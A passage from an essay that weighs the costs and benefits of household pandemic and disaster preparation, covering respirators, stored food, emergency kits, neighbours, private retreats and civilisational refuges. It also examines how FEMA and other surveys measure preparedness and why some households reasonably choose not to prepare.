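Lessler and Metcalf give a reason to doubt that shoppers will have much notice. They modelled a virus that needs five mutations to spread efficiently between people. If it enters a human with four of them, it will almost certainly acquire the fifth, but with two or fewer it will almost certainly fail. Viruses that cause pandemics therefore tend to be almost able to spread efficiently when they enter humans, without a series of small failed outbreaks first. The viruses behind the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19 could both already spread efficiently when scientists detected them. A household might still have some weeks between the first reports abroad and the first local cases,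 but every other household would have the same weeks to buy supplies. Another reader of Kaufman's post recalled that replacement filters took two or three months to arrive in April 2020, which is a reason to buy spare filters with the mask.

In UKHSA's scenario for a new coronavirus, scientists take about three months to develop an effective vaccine and begin giving it to people, compared with about eleven in 2020. Even so, the scenario has 100,000 British deaths in the first year, or 0.15 per cent of the population. Faster vaccines would leave fewer deaths for a mask to prevent, but people would also need to wear one for less time, so the mask might prevent a larger share of the remaining deaths. Airfinity estimated that a strong pandemic defence system would cut the chance of a COVID-like pandemic in the next ten years from 27.5 per cent to 8 per cent, according to Asia Insurance Review's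 *A new COVID 19 like pandemic could arise in next ten years*. If the risk of death fell in proportion, the mask would be worth about $4,100.

With Kaufman's other inputs, a $60 mask would still provide $1,000 of benefit to a household that valued its safety at $1 million per death avoided, a fourteenth of the American government's value of a statistical life. The mask is worth its price at any valuation above $60,000 per death avoided.

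| Single change to Kaufman's inputs | Benefit of the mask |
|---|---|
| None | $14,000 |
| Owner wears it through a quarter of exposure | $4,300 |
| Strong defences cut the risk from 27.5 to 8 per decade | $4,100 |
| Owner is a teenager | $3,900 |
| No pandemic as bad as 1918 can happen | $1,400 |
| 90% chance of buying one in time anyway | $1,400 |
| Value of a statistical life is $1 million | $1,000 |
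| Owner is 30 and the disease mostly spares the young | $700 |

No single change in the table comes close to reversing the result, but several together can. Someone who would wear the mask for only a quarter of their exposure, expects strong defences and is 90 per cent sure of finding a mask in time gets about $124 of benefit, roughly twice the price of the more expensive masks. If that person also rules out a pandemic as severe as 1918's, the benefit falls to $12 and the mask is not worth buying, though assuming both strong defences and a milder worst case partly counts the same thing twice.

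The inputs most worth debating are therefore the chance of a very deadly pandemic, the chance of a shortage, and the owner's willingness to wear the mask. A person who knows they would leave it in its box has no reason to buy one, whatever the odds. For an adult who would wear it, a benefit of several hundred to a few thousand dollars is easier to defend than $14,000 and is still many times the price. The renter in the previous section, who might reasonably refuse $150 of protective equipment, has much less reason to refuse a $30 mask.

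### Food, medicine and water

Stored food helps much less than a mask in most pandemics, because shops usually stay open and taps usually run. A full larder does let a household stay out of the shops for a few weeks while infections are at their worst, and it is some comfort if everyone at home is ill at once.

A couple who keep three weeks of tinned and dried food, at $6 per person per day, would spend about $250. If they eat the oldest food first and replace it, the stock costs them only the interest they could have earned on that money and the food that spoils. At 5 per cent interest, with $10 of waste a year, this comes to about $225 over ten years.

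On Kaufman's figures, each of them has a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in a pandemic over that decade, an expected loss of $28,000 at $14 million per life. If shopping accounts for a tenth of their exposure and three well-chosen weeks contain a fifth of the danger, staying out of shops for those weeks removes 2 per cent of the risk. That is worth $560 each, or $1,120 together, about five times the cost. It would be worth far less if one of them worked on a hospital ward and would be exposed to the virus anyway.

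The food is worth less if the couple already own masks. If a respirator cuts the virus they inhale in the shop to a tenth, only a tenth of the food's benefit remains, or $112. Adding the full value of the food to the full value of the masks would count most of the same avoided infections twice.

The food would also spare the couple some hardship. Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic with COVID's toll at 18 to 26 per cent over a decade. If it is 20 per cent, and in a third of such pandemics the couple would spend a fortnight in isolation with nobody to fetch groceries, which they would pay $500 to avoid, the benefit is about $33. That brings the total benefit to $145, against a cost of $225. The other $80 would have to come from using the food in storms, power cuts and spells of unemployment. It very likely would, but then pandemics are only part of the reason for keeping the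 food. A fourth week of food would add less than the third, since the couple would use it only if the emergency lasted that long.

These inputs are guesses, and the couple could reasonably change any of them by a factor of three. Such changes can reverse the answer for food, because the calculation is much closer than the one for masks.

The value of storing medicine depends almost entirely on who lives in the house. A healthy couple need something for fever and perhaps rehydration salts, which cost a few dollars. For someone who takes insulin or drugs for epilepsy, a gap in supply can be fatal. If the chance of a serious interruption over ten years is 1 in 50, and the chance that such an interruption kills the patient is 1 in 200, the risk of death is 1 in 10,000. A spare month of medicine that removed this risk would be worth $1,400. The main obstacle is often a doctor or insurer who will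 not approve an early refill.

Water is the least relevant of the three to pandemics, since the reasons for storing it come from other emergencies. Four weeks of drinking water for two people also weighs 168 kilograms, which is a lot to keep in a cupboard in a small flat.

### The same money in savings

The couple could put the $250 in a savings account instead. If that saved them from taking out three one-year loans of $250 at 30 per cent interest over the decade, they would avoid $225 in interest and still have the $250. Over ten years, most households with no savings face three bills they cannot pay, so this benefit is far more certain than the one from the food, and it does not depend on any view about pandemics. A household with no savings should build them first.

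If a couple already have a few months' expenses in the bank, another $250 would rarely spare them a loan, while the food gives them something they lack and couldn't buy if shops ran out. In a pandemic, $250 would cover about a day and a half of wages for someone earning $20 an hour. That would help a worker who needs to stay at home with a cough, but would do little in a long lay-off.

Keeping the mask's $60 price in savings would be worth $54 over the decade, based on the same three avoided loans. That is less than every figure in the table of mask benefits, including the $700 for a young adult at low risk from the disease. If buying the mask meant adding $60 to a credit card at 30 per cent and leaving the balance unpaid for ten years, the debt would reach about $830. The mask would still be worth buying under most of the single changes to the assumptions, but not for that young adult or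 for anyone who accepted several of the pessimistic assumptions at once.

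## Supplies, neighbours and retreats: what protects people in disasters

The last section's estimate of the value of three weeks' stored food relied on guesses about how much harm the food would prevent. Storms, earthquakes and floods should provide better figures, because they are common and strike households both with and without supplies. Researchers comparing the two groups have so far not found that households with emergency kits fare better.

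### Emergency kits

In 2016, the American nursing researcher Tara Heagele reviewed the evidence on disaster supply kits in the United States. According to *The Promotion of 'Grab Bags' as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*, a paper about the packed bags that governments recommend, she found little evidence that kits work and little published work on how their contents are chosen.

The best-known test since then, *Does Preparedness Matter?* (Clay, Goetschius and colleagues, 2019), is based on interviews with 1,114 New York households between 21 and 34 months after Hurricane Sandy hit the city in 2012. Having a kit, stored medicine or an evacuation plan did not reduce the risk of a bad outcome. Households with an evacuation plan did worse, with 2.4 times the odds of saying that they had not recovered and 2.3 times the odds of having used medical services.

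Households with a plan also had 1.4 times the odds of property damage. An evacuation plan cannot cause flood damage, so this suggests that households with and without plans faced different risks. People who lived near the water or were in poor health probably had more reason to plan and were also more likely to be harmed. Clay and colleagues advise officials to consider the lack of evidence before spending money on telling people to prepare. That is reasonable, but the differences in risk could be hiding a real benefit.

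The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met the same difficulty after Hurricane Ian in 2022. It posted questionnaires to 5,000 households in south-west Florida, outside the mandatory evacuation zone, and 1,342 replied. About 62 per cent had a kit when the storm arrived. Among households where everyone stayed put, those with medicine in their kits had about twice the odds of making a trip to fetch medicine in the first 72 hours, the opposite of what we would expect if kits made people self-sufficient. The agency did not ask which medicines the kits contained or how ill anyone was, so a household with only aspirin in its kit counted as having stocked medicine even if someone there had severe diabetes.

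Randomised trials would remove this problem, because chance would decide who had a kit. *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness* (Amberson, Heagele and colleagues, 2024) covers 17 trials and similar studies of programmes that encourage households to prepare, with 6,149 participants. Six of them were about safety planning for victims of domestic violence. Only two randomised trials, with 403 people in total, could be combined to estimate whether the programmes increased supplies. The estimate was a sixfold rise in the odds, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 284, so the programmes might have greatly increased supplies or reduced them.

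Almost all these studies measured whether people prepared, not whether preparing helped them. In one American trial, 95 per cent of people who attended classes then stored water, compared with 80 per cent of those who got leaflets in the post. No disaster followed, so the trial could not show whether the water helped. *Nurses Taking on Readiness Measures (N-TORM)* describes a smaller study in which a nurse took 31 elderly or frail people through a booklet and gave each of them a free kit. Their average preparedness score, which counted the supplies they had just been given, rose from 5.5 to 20.2.

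### Why better evidence is hard to get

To test emergency kits properly, researchers would have to hand them out at random and wait for a disaster. Suppose a disaster kills someone in 2 of every 1,000 households it strikes, and a kit halves that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 stricken households, half of them with kits, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If such disasters strike 1 household in 100 each year, a five-year trial would have to enrol nearly a million households. The trial could be much smaller if it measured more common harms, such as days without clean water or missed doses of medicine.

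Indirect evidence supports some of the contents. Water clearly prevents dehydration, and the case for medicine is also strong. After the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, at least 283 people reportedly died because existing illnesses worsened when they could not get care. Many survivors had fled without their drugs or a record of what they took. A spare month of tablets might have saved some of those who died, if they had taken it with them when they fled. The second premise, that household measures reduce harm, is therefore well supported for particular items and people, but unproven for the standard kit.

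Kits may also help people who don't own them. *An assessment of nurses' perceived and actual household emergency preparedness* (Brown, McMullan and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that nurses are less likely to report for duty if they think going to work puts their families at risk. Emergency medical workers whose households had made plans were more than twice as willing to help a worse-hit community. These findings are mostly based on what people say they would do. *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, a review of disaster research, lists mass desertion of posts among the popular beliefs that the research contradicts. Preparing nurses' households may therefore improve attendance less than the surveys suggest.

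### Neighbours

The 2011 tsunami killed more than 18,400 people, and nothing on an official checklist would have saved most of them. The first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake. That was enough time for a healthy adult to walk to high ground, but many old and infirm people needed help to get there. Neighbours, relatives and volunteer firefighters carried some of them on their backs and drove others up on mopeds.

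Daniel Aldrich, an American political scientist, has tried to measure how much such help mattered. He uses the term social capital for the networks, norms and trust that help people cooperate. *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami* (Aldrich and Sawada, 2015) compared the towns, villages and cities on that stretch of coast, where between none and 10 per cent of residents had died. The height of the wave and the amount of social capital were both strongly related to the death rate. So was local support for Japan's long-ruling party, perhaps because it steered public money to loyal districts.

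A town is a large unit for studying neighbours, so Ye and Aldrich (2019), in *Substitute or Complement?*, repeated the exercise with all 561 flooded neighbourhoods, which had about 1,400 residents each. Their index of social capital was based on the number of cultural centres, public facilities such as gyms and libraries, and non-profit organisations. They allowed for the height of the wave and the sea wall, the distance to the nearest mountain, the share of old people and several other differences. More social capital went with fewer deaths only among people over 65 and in neighbourhoods with less education and lower-status jobs.

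The index is crude because libraries measure friendship only indirectly, and neighbourhoods with many libraries may differ in other, unmeasured ways. The pattern still supports Ye and Aldrich's explanation, because the benefit appeared among older residents, who were the most likely to need carrying. If the index merely identified safer places, younger residents should have been safer there too, although fewer of them died, which makes a difference harder to detect.

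Social ties also contributed to deaths that afternoon. Other researchers found that people who lived with someone else were more likely to die on the day than people who lived alone. Many victims drove back for children or parents and were caught in traffic when the water came. Households can prepare for this at no cost by agreeing beforehand who will fetch whom.

One family can do little about the number of cultural centres nearby, but it can get to know its neighbours, and infirm people who live alone have the most to gain from this. In a pandemic a neighbour might also bring the infection, but leaving groceries on the doorstep provides most of the help with little of the risk.

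### Whether people turn on each other

Many survivalists expect neighbours to become a danger. Kurt Saxon's "killer caravans" of looters were an early example of this fear, and the European preppers in the first section pictured something similar in a serious collapse. According to Auf der Heide's *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, emergency planners often hold beliefs about panic and looting that research has found to be wrong, and they can respond badly as a result. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, amid exaggerated reports of violence in New Orleans, police officers answering a report of gunfire shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge and killed two.

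The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli helped found the first disaster research centre in 1963 and spent the rest of his career sending researchers to study how disaster victims behaved. In *Looting and antisocial behavior in disasters*, he reports that helping is much more common than preying on others, and that crime usually falls. Some apparent crime is rescue work, such as breaking into locked buildings to search for survivors. When an earthquake brought down a freeway in Oakland in 1989, residents and passing drivers climbed the wreckage with ropes and makeshift ladders to reach the injured.

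The magazine Reason reports that Quarantelli's research found only four cases of open mass looting in the United States, including the New York blackout of 1977, the island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, and the area around Homestead, Florida, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

### When help does not come

Survivalists can reply that most of this research is about local disasters, where the next town still has electricity, the army arrives within days, and people behave well because they expect to face their neighbours and the police again soon. Such cases don't show what people would do if help were not coming.

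Quarantelli's work gives this reply some support. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay the SSRC published after Katrina, he argued that catastrophes need different planning from even major disasters, and gave St. Croix, Homestead and New Orleans as examples. Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of the homes on St. Croix, so people could not simply move in with relatives nearby. In two of the places where he found open looting, then, almost everything had failed at once. New York in 1977 fits less well, because its blackout lasted about a day and left the buildings standing. A blackout of similar length in 2003 caused little looting there, so a city's condition beforehand must matter as well as the damage.

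The evidence from longer emergencies is mixed. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no mains electricity for most of a year, and the government accepted an estimate of nearly 3,000 more deaths than normal in the first six months. Order did not collapse, and many of those who died were old or ill. Interrupted medical care was a greater danger to them than their neighbours were, so a cool place to keep insulin was more useful to a household there than a rifle.

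The siege of Leningrad, which began in 1941 and lasted 872 days, killed about 800,000 civilians or more, mostly through hunger. People stole ration cards, and police arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism in a city of more than two million, but the authorities kept distributing bread throughout. For five weeks in the first winter, people without jobs received 125 grams a day, roughly 300 calories. Three weeks' worth of normal food, eaten alongside the ration, would have made up about 70 per cent of their shortfall over those five weeks, though the starvation went on into the spring. This is the strongest historical case for storing food at home, which did not require a retreat.

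Somalia comes closest to the collapse that survivalists describe. The central government fell in January 1991, and armed factions fought over what remained. More than 200,000 people died in the famine that followed. Farming families between the two main rivers grew and stored their own food, but they suffered worst because their grain attracted militias, who plundered it.

Survivalists are right that violence can become widespread when no authority can restrain armed groups. In sieges and civil wars, however, those groups were mostly organised factions that a single family could not have fought off. These conflicts also involve people who intend harm from the beginning, so anyone who judges by them may overestimate the danger in a pandemic or a power grid failure, where nobody gains by making things worse.

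### The private retreat

A remote house helps most against dangers that are concentrated in cities or that spread through contact. Nuclear war is the clearest example. An American government study of 1979 estimated that an all-out exchange with the Soviet Union would kill between 35 and 77 per cent of Americans within 30 days, so many people's survival would depend on where they were. In a pandemic, isolation reduces infection for as long as the household maintains it. A remote house is little help in an economic slump, and a cabin in a forest is dangerous in a wildfire.

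A remote retreat protects only people who reach it in time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, so an owner who lives three hours from their retreat would have to leave because of a rumour, probably several times in a lifetime. A family fleeing a pandemic might bring the virus with them. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, raises the same concern about warning time for the bunkers that governments keep for officials. Switzerland avoided much of this problem by building shelters near people's homes, with more places than it has residents.

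In about 2013 the American company Vivos was selling places in its bunkers for $50,000 each, including a year's food. If avoiding a death is worth $14 million, a place is worth its price if it removes a risk of dying of at least about 1 in 280. Kaufman estimates the risk of dying in a pandemic over ten years at 1 in 500. A bunker place that removed all of that risk would be worth $28,000, and a $50 mask may remove half of it.

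A house in the country keeps its resale value, so most of its price is not a cost. If a family ties up $200,000 that could have earned 5 per cent, and spends $5,000 a year on tax and repairs, the retreat costs $15,000 a year. For four people, that is worth paying if it removes a yearly risk of death of about 0.027 per cent each. Kaufman's figure for the total risk from pandemics is 0.02 per cent, so pandemics alone cannot justify the retreat. A family that puts its yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war or collapse at 0.1 per cent, and expects to reach the retreat in time half the time, would get $28,000 of benefit a year. The decision depends almost entirely on that 0.1 per cent, which nobody can estimate well. If the family would enjoy the house every summer anyway, a much smaller risk would justify buying it.

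Supplies at a retreat also run out. Beckstead reports that one American builder's shelters could support their occupants for between six months and five years. After that, the owners would need to grow their own food, and long before then they would need things they could not make, such as antibiotics, pump parts and fuel. Mel Tappan was describing this dependence when he complained that Oregon had too few plumbers. Unless they have spent years getting to know people nearby, newcomers also have fewer neighbours likely to help them, as neighbours saved old people on the Japanese coast. Those who move permanently take on everyday risks too, since a heart attack is more dangerous two hours from a hospital.

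Isolation can keep out epidemics without protecting a group from violence among its members. *Biodefense Shelters*, Vaniver's essay on protection from engineered diseases, cites Pitcairn Island in the Pacific as proof that a small group can live without outside contact. The mutineers from HMS *Bounty* and their Polynesian companions did so for 18 years from 1790, and no epidemic from outside reached them. But when an American ship called in 1808, only one of the 15 men who had landed was alive, and other settlers had killed most of the rest.

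### Refuges for humanity

Some researchers have proposed shelters to keep enough people alive to rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe that would otherwise end it. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a permanently occupied refuge for as few as 100 people. Jason Matheny, who works on catastrophic risk, pointed out that fewer than 100 founders first settled the Americas and Polynesia. He accepted that 100 survivors would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but thought this a small setback compared with extinction.

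Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that such a refuge makes sense only if a global catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. He found that few of the proposed catastrophes fit. Earthquakes and hurricanes are too small, and an alien invasion or a runaway AI would probably destroy the shelters too. Most of the others would leave many survivors elsewhere. Nuclear submarine crews can stay under water for more than 90 days, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live far from everyone else and can feed themselves.

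The case for refuges is stronger if the goal is to rebuild industrial society as well as to survive. The historian Joel Mokyr has argued that modern technology grew out of a particular scientific culture, which might never have arisen a second time. If he is right, isolated peoples might preserve the species without ever rebuilding industry, and a refuge would need people trained in science. Hanson concluded nearly the opposite, that a refuge should contain real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because 100 people cannot run an industrial society. Beckstead thought the most promising use of a refuge was to keep food, tools and skilled people together in a well-organised group after a collapse. He still guessed that money spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or on ways to produce food in a crisis, would do more good.

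Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is more hopeful about refuges, partly because it considers other uses for them. Scientists in a refuge could work on vaccines and treatments during an outbreak, which would help people outside too. It also thinks refuges could preserve humane values through a collapse.

Refuges of this kind improve any one person's chance of survival very little. Suppose one costs $100 million, houses 100 people, and has a 1 per cent chance of being the only place where anyone survives. On average, it would save one person now alive, at about seven times what the American government will spend to prevent a death. Beckstead accepts that the cost per life saved is unimpressive, and says the argument for refuges depends on how much weight one gives to the generations that would otherwise never exist.

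The two purposes also call for different buildings. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) propose a refuge cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under the sea or in space, that grows or makes its own food. Because nobody knows when a catastrophe will come, people would have to live there all the time, in numbers large enough to found a new population. A family retreat usually stands empty and holds one household. The managers of a refuge would choose residents for their skills and their ability to have children, so they might well reject a 60-year-old couple who had offered to fund it.

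## How prepared households are, and when being unprepared is reasonable

The fourth premise is that most households lack the measures worth having. Kaufman's figure of one household in twenty was a guess. Survey estimates of the share of Americans with emergency supplies at home range from a quarter to more than four-fifths, and much of that difference comes from how the question was worded.

### American surveys

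The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief in the United States, has surveyed the public about preparedness every year since 2013. In FEMA's *National Household Survey, 2015*, based on telephone interviews with 5,008 adults, 68 per cent had enough supplies at home for three days. FEMA (2020) announced that Americans were becoming better prepared and that 81 per cent had gathered supplies. The figure was 33 per cent in FEMA's *2022 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2023) and 48 per cent in its *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness*.

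The table also includes figures for 2019 and 2021 cited in *Characterizing Emergency Supply Kit Possession in the United States During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Schnall, Kieszak and colleagues, 2022), a study led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Year | Have supplies | Took three or more actions | How FEMA interviewed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 68% | – | Telephone |
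| 2019 | 80% | 62% | Telephone |
| 2020 | 81% | 68% | Telephone |
| 2021 | 45% | 59% | Telephone and online |
| 2022 | 33% | 55% | Telephone and online |
| 2023 | 48% | 57% | Online |

Americans' emergency supplies appeared to halve in 2021 because FEMA changed its survey question. Through 2020, FEMA asked what people had. Its 2020 list contained six actions, one of which was having supplies to last three or more days, according to *How Does Your Preparedness Compare?* (2020) from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB). From 2021, FEMA asked what people had done "in the last year" to prepare and offered twelve actions, including "assemble or update supplies". A family that packed a box in 2018 and never opened it again would truthfully say yes in 2020 and no in 2022.

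Both figures could therefore be right. If 81 per cent of people had supplies and 33 per cent had added to them in the past year, about two owners in five had done so, as we would expect if the average owner restocked every two and a half years. The figures for savings fell in the same way. Ready WV's *FEMA Releases 2018 Survey Results on Household Preparedness* (2019) reports that about two-thirds of adults had set aside some money for an emergency in 2018. The share was about the same in 2020, but in 2022 only 36 per cent said they had saved for a rainy day in the last year. The share with an emergency plan fell much less, from 48 to 41 per cent, perhaps because many people counted a plan they already had.

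FEMA also changed its interviewing that year, so it is unclear exactly how much of the fall is due to the wording. FEMA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* (2021) gives the response rate of the 2020 telephone survey as less than 1 per cent. People who agree to a phone survey about disasters are probably keener on preparing than people who refuse. FEMA adjusted its results for age, income and similar traits, but not for this keenness, so 81 per cent was probably too high even as a measure of who had supplies.

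Neither wording nor sampling error explains the jump from 33 to 48 per cent between 2022 and 2023, since the wording stayed the same and sampling error is only about one percentage point. FEMA described the jump as one of several "big shifts" in how people prepared. Part of it may come from dropping telephone interviews. The order of the options may also matter. In FEMA's 2022 questionnaire, the three most common answers were the first three on the list, in the same order, and supplies came eighth. We would expect this if some people ticked the first few actions that applied to them and moved on. Changes of ten or fifteen points from one year to the next are therefore poor evidence that people's behaviour has changed.

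Another problem is that many people have supplies by accident. In a 2013 government housing survey, 86 per cent of owner-occupied households had enough non-perishable food for three days, according to RISMedia's *Emergency and Disaster Preparedness of U.S. Households* (2014). *Cognitive Pretesting of 2017 American Housing Survey Modules* (Virgile, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that when Census Bureau researchers later tested such questions in interviews, many people said they had emergency food or water simply because they had that much in the house. People were also unsure whether the question meant food deliberately set aside. For the fourth premise, it is more useful to count all the food in the house, because food bought for ordinary meals is just as filling in an emergency.

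Far fewer households have deliberately put together an emergency kit. Schnall and colleagues surveyed 3,625 adults in autumn 2020 and 6,455 in spring 2021. When the researchers defined a kit as basic items stored together, about a third of respondents said they had one. Only 27 per cent ticked an "easy to get to" kit on a list of preparations. Nearly 70 per cent of the kits contained food, so about a quarter of households had a kit with food in it during the pandemic.

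The premise therefore holds for some measures but not others. Most American households have three days of food. Most have no packed kit, and few could last more than two weeks without water or power, according to the Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, a summary of FEMA's 2024 survey. There is no figure for how many own a reusable respirator, which did far better than food in the earlier calculations, because FEMA's twelve actions and the CDC's list of kit contents both leave out masks. Most homes probably don't have one, since it is an unusual purchase.

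### New Zealand and Britain

New Zealand faces earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, and its emergency agency, NEMA, surveys residents' preparedness every year. The 2024 survey was an online questionnaire answered by 1,683 people (*2024 Annual Preparedness Survey*). In 2026, preparedness was at a five-year high, yet more than half of respondents had done nothing to prepare in the past year (*When disaster strikes, will your household have a plan?*, 2026). In the same results, 89 per cent thought it important for their household to be able to manage alone for several days after a large emergency, and 40 per cent regularly discussed preparations at home. Like FEMA's, the question about the past year misses people who finished preparing earlier, so this result doesn't mean that half the country is unprepared.

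In Britain, three in ten people told YouGov during the buying surge of 2026 that they had a stockpile, close to the American figure for kits. Many had bought supplies only in the previous month, so the share may have been lower before the government's campaign.

### Who counts as prepared for a pandemic

FEMA began asking about pandemics in 2021, a year after COVID-19 arrived. Mitcham and Watson (2025), of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, used the answers in *The Positive Influence of Individual-Level Disaster Preparedness* to study whether people who prepare for disasters in general also prepare for pandemics.

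FEMA surveyed a new sample of more than 7,000 adults each year from 2021 to 2023, so the study doesn't follow the same people over time. Mitcham and Watson left out the 10 to 15 per cent who answered "don't know" to a relevant question, which left about 6,300 people a year after weighting. FEMA asked everyone which of twelve actions they had taken in the last year to prepare for disasters, and asked the same question about a pandemic. The researchers counted anyone who chose three or more actions as prepared, because FEMA uses that cutoff in its own reports. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

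| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared for a disaster | 62.0% | 58.3% | 60.9% |
| Prepared for a pandemic | 54.0% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| Average number of pandemic actions | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Adjusted odds ratio | 21.35 | 9.26 | 6.75 |
| Prepared for a pandemic, among those prepared for a disaster | 79% | 64% | 59% |
| Prepared for a pandemic, among everyone else | 13% | 14% | 14% |

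Before adjustment for other factors, disaster-prepared people were about six times as likely as everyone else to be prepared for a pandemic in 2021, and about four times as likely in 2023. Mitcham and Watson describe them as 21.35, 9.26 and 6.75 "times more likely" to be prepared, which overstates the results because these figures are odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and it can be much larger than the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is common. In 2023, 59 per cent of disaster-prepared people were also prepared for a pandemic, which is odds of 1.44 to 1. The odds among everyone else were 0.16 to 1, so the odds ratio was about 9. Adjusting for age, race, education, gender and attitudes to preparing lowers it to 6.75.

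The last two rows also show that the whole decline came from people who were still preparing for something. Among people who had not prepared for disasters, the share prepared for a pandemic hardly changed. In spring 2021, those still preparing described their preparations over the past year as being for a pandemic, but by 2023 many no longer did. Mitcham and Watson suggest that people had tired of the subject and gone back to normal life, which is plausible. The decline doesn't show that households were less ready, because anyone who bought masks in 2020 and still had them in 2023 would have nothing to report for the last year.

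A bigger weakness is the list of actions. It includes knowing evacuation routes, insuring property and safeguarding documents, so someone who did those three things would count as prepared for a pandemic without owning a mask or a spare week of medicine. In 2023, 15 per cent of people said they had learned evacuation routes to prepare for a pandemic, although there is usually nowhere to evacuate to. Someone who spent the year buying respirators, a month of food and extra insulin could tick only "assemble or update supplies", and perhaps the vague "make your home safer", and would count as unprepared.

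Using one list for both questions also inflates the link between the two kinds of preparedness, because the same supplies can count towards both. Mitcham and Watson acknowledge this and recommend that FEMA work with public health agencies on a better list. Only 16 to 25 per cent of people ticked exactly the same actions for both questions, so they did distinguish between them to some extent.

The share of Americans ready for a pandemic could therefore be higher or lower than 41.3 per cent. In FEMA's 2023 results, a larger share, 65 per cent, said they were prepared for a pandemic, compared with 51 per cent for disasters in general. Lack of awareness does not fully explain why the others did not say so, since 82 per cent of everyone surveyed thought a pandemic was likely to affect them. A better survey would ask what people have at home now, but FEMA has cut its pandemic questions, according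 to its *Narrative of Changes*, a summary of revisions to the questionnaire. It has also added questions about what stops people from preparing.

### Reasons that need not be mistakes

Some people who haven't prepared have forgotten or keep putting it off, and some plan to buy supplies when a warning comes. Others have reasons for not preparing that they would still hold if they knew the facts, so by their own standards they are not under-preparing.

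New Zealanders name cost as the biggest barrier to preparing, and Americans also named it in FEMA's 2024 survey. FEMA's 2023 results suggest that cost does hold poorer people back. Among people FEMA classed as socioeconomically disadvantaged, 41 per cent had assembled or updated supplies in the last year, against 50 per cent of everyone else, and 24 per cent had saved money, against 35 per cent. The gap almost vanished for actions that cost little or nothing. About 37 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 38 per cent of the others had made a plan, and 31 per cent of each had learned their evacuation routes. If poorer people were less interested in preparing, they should have lagged on these actions too.

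Money still explains only a small part of why households nationally are unprepared. Half of the better-off group had done nothing about their supplies either, and if the poorer group matched them, the overall figure would rise only from 48 to about 50 per cent. In the CDC study, slightly more than a fifth of people agreed that a kit costs a lot, and about half disagreed. Among those with household incomes below $25,000, about 29 per cent agreed. Overall, people who agreed were more likely to own a kit than people who disagreed, presumably because some of them had recently bought one.

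NEMA's director general, Dave Gawn, responds to complaints about cost by pointing out that a plan is free, and advises people to "plan now, shop later". That is sound advice for an earthquake, which may separate families, but a planned meeting place is no use to most families in a pandemic, because they are at home together.

**Space.** Schnall and colleagues point out that kits need storage room, and that households with little of it are often the ones that cannot easily leave in an emergency. In a flat that rents for £30 per square metre a month, a box of supplies measuring 50 cm by 50 cm takes up £900 of rented space over ten years, far more than its contents are worth. If the box fits under a bed where nothing else would go, the space is free. A family in a house with a garage and a family of four in two rooms can therefore reasonably make different decisions about storing 36 litres of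 water.

American Rifleman's *FEMA Notes Decline In Disaster Preparedness* reports that 72 per cent of people in FEMA's 2024 survey expected aid from family. Evidence from the Japanese tsunami suggests that this expectation is reasonable, and a relative ten miles away can offer a kitchen, a bed and a lift. This works best when the disaster doesn't reach both homes. A pandemic reaches both in the same month, and the relative will be short of masks if everybody else is.

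FEMA found in 2023 that only half of adults, and 39 per cent of those over 60, both believed that preparing would help in a disaster and felt able to do it. FEMA treats this as a lack of confidence that can be fixed with testimonials from people their communities trust. But researchers comparing households after disasters have not found that those with kits do better, so sceptics who have read the studies have better reason for doubt than FEMA allows, and testimonials would be weak evidence against that research.

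Few people seem to be sceptics of that kind, though. About three-quarters of the CDC's respondents agreed that a kit would improve their chance of surviving a disaster, and 4 per cent disagreed. Yet in spring 2021, only 42 per cent of those who agreed had a kit.

Some people face more pressing risks than a catastrophe. In FEMA's 2024 survey, health and paying the bills were among people's biggest worries. A person with untreated high blood pressure will usually gain more from seeing a doctor than from storing any amount of food, and a tenant two months behind on the rent faces a near-certain disaster. People without such troubles still have reason to give small risks of death some attention. On Kaufman's figures, an American has a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in a pandemic over a decade. Most people wear a seat belt, although their risk of dying on the roads, at roughly 40,000 deaths a year,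 is only a little over half as large.

### Expecting to be rescued

Relying on the state creates a problem of moral hazard that relying on a sister mostly doesn't. People who know that someone else will bear part of a loss have less reason to avoid it.

Suppose a $100 measure would prevent a $20,000 loss that has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The expected benefit is $200, so the measure is worth buying. If the government pays 60 per cent of such losses, the household's own expected benefit falls to $80, so it sensibly doesn't buy the measure. On average, this leaves the household $20 better off, taxpayers $120 worse off and the country as a whole $100 poorer. The household has prepared enough by its own preferences but too little by the social standard.

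A government could try to get households to prepare by announcing that it will not help them after a disaster. Few people would believe it, because an elected government is unlikely to leave families homeless after a flood, and households that expect help will still not prepare.

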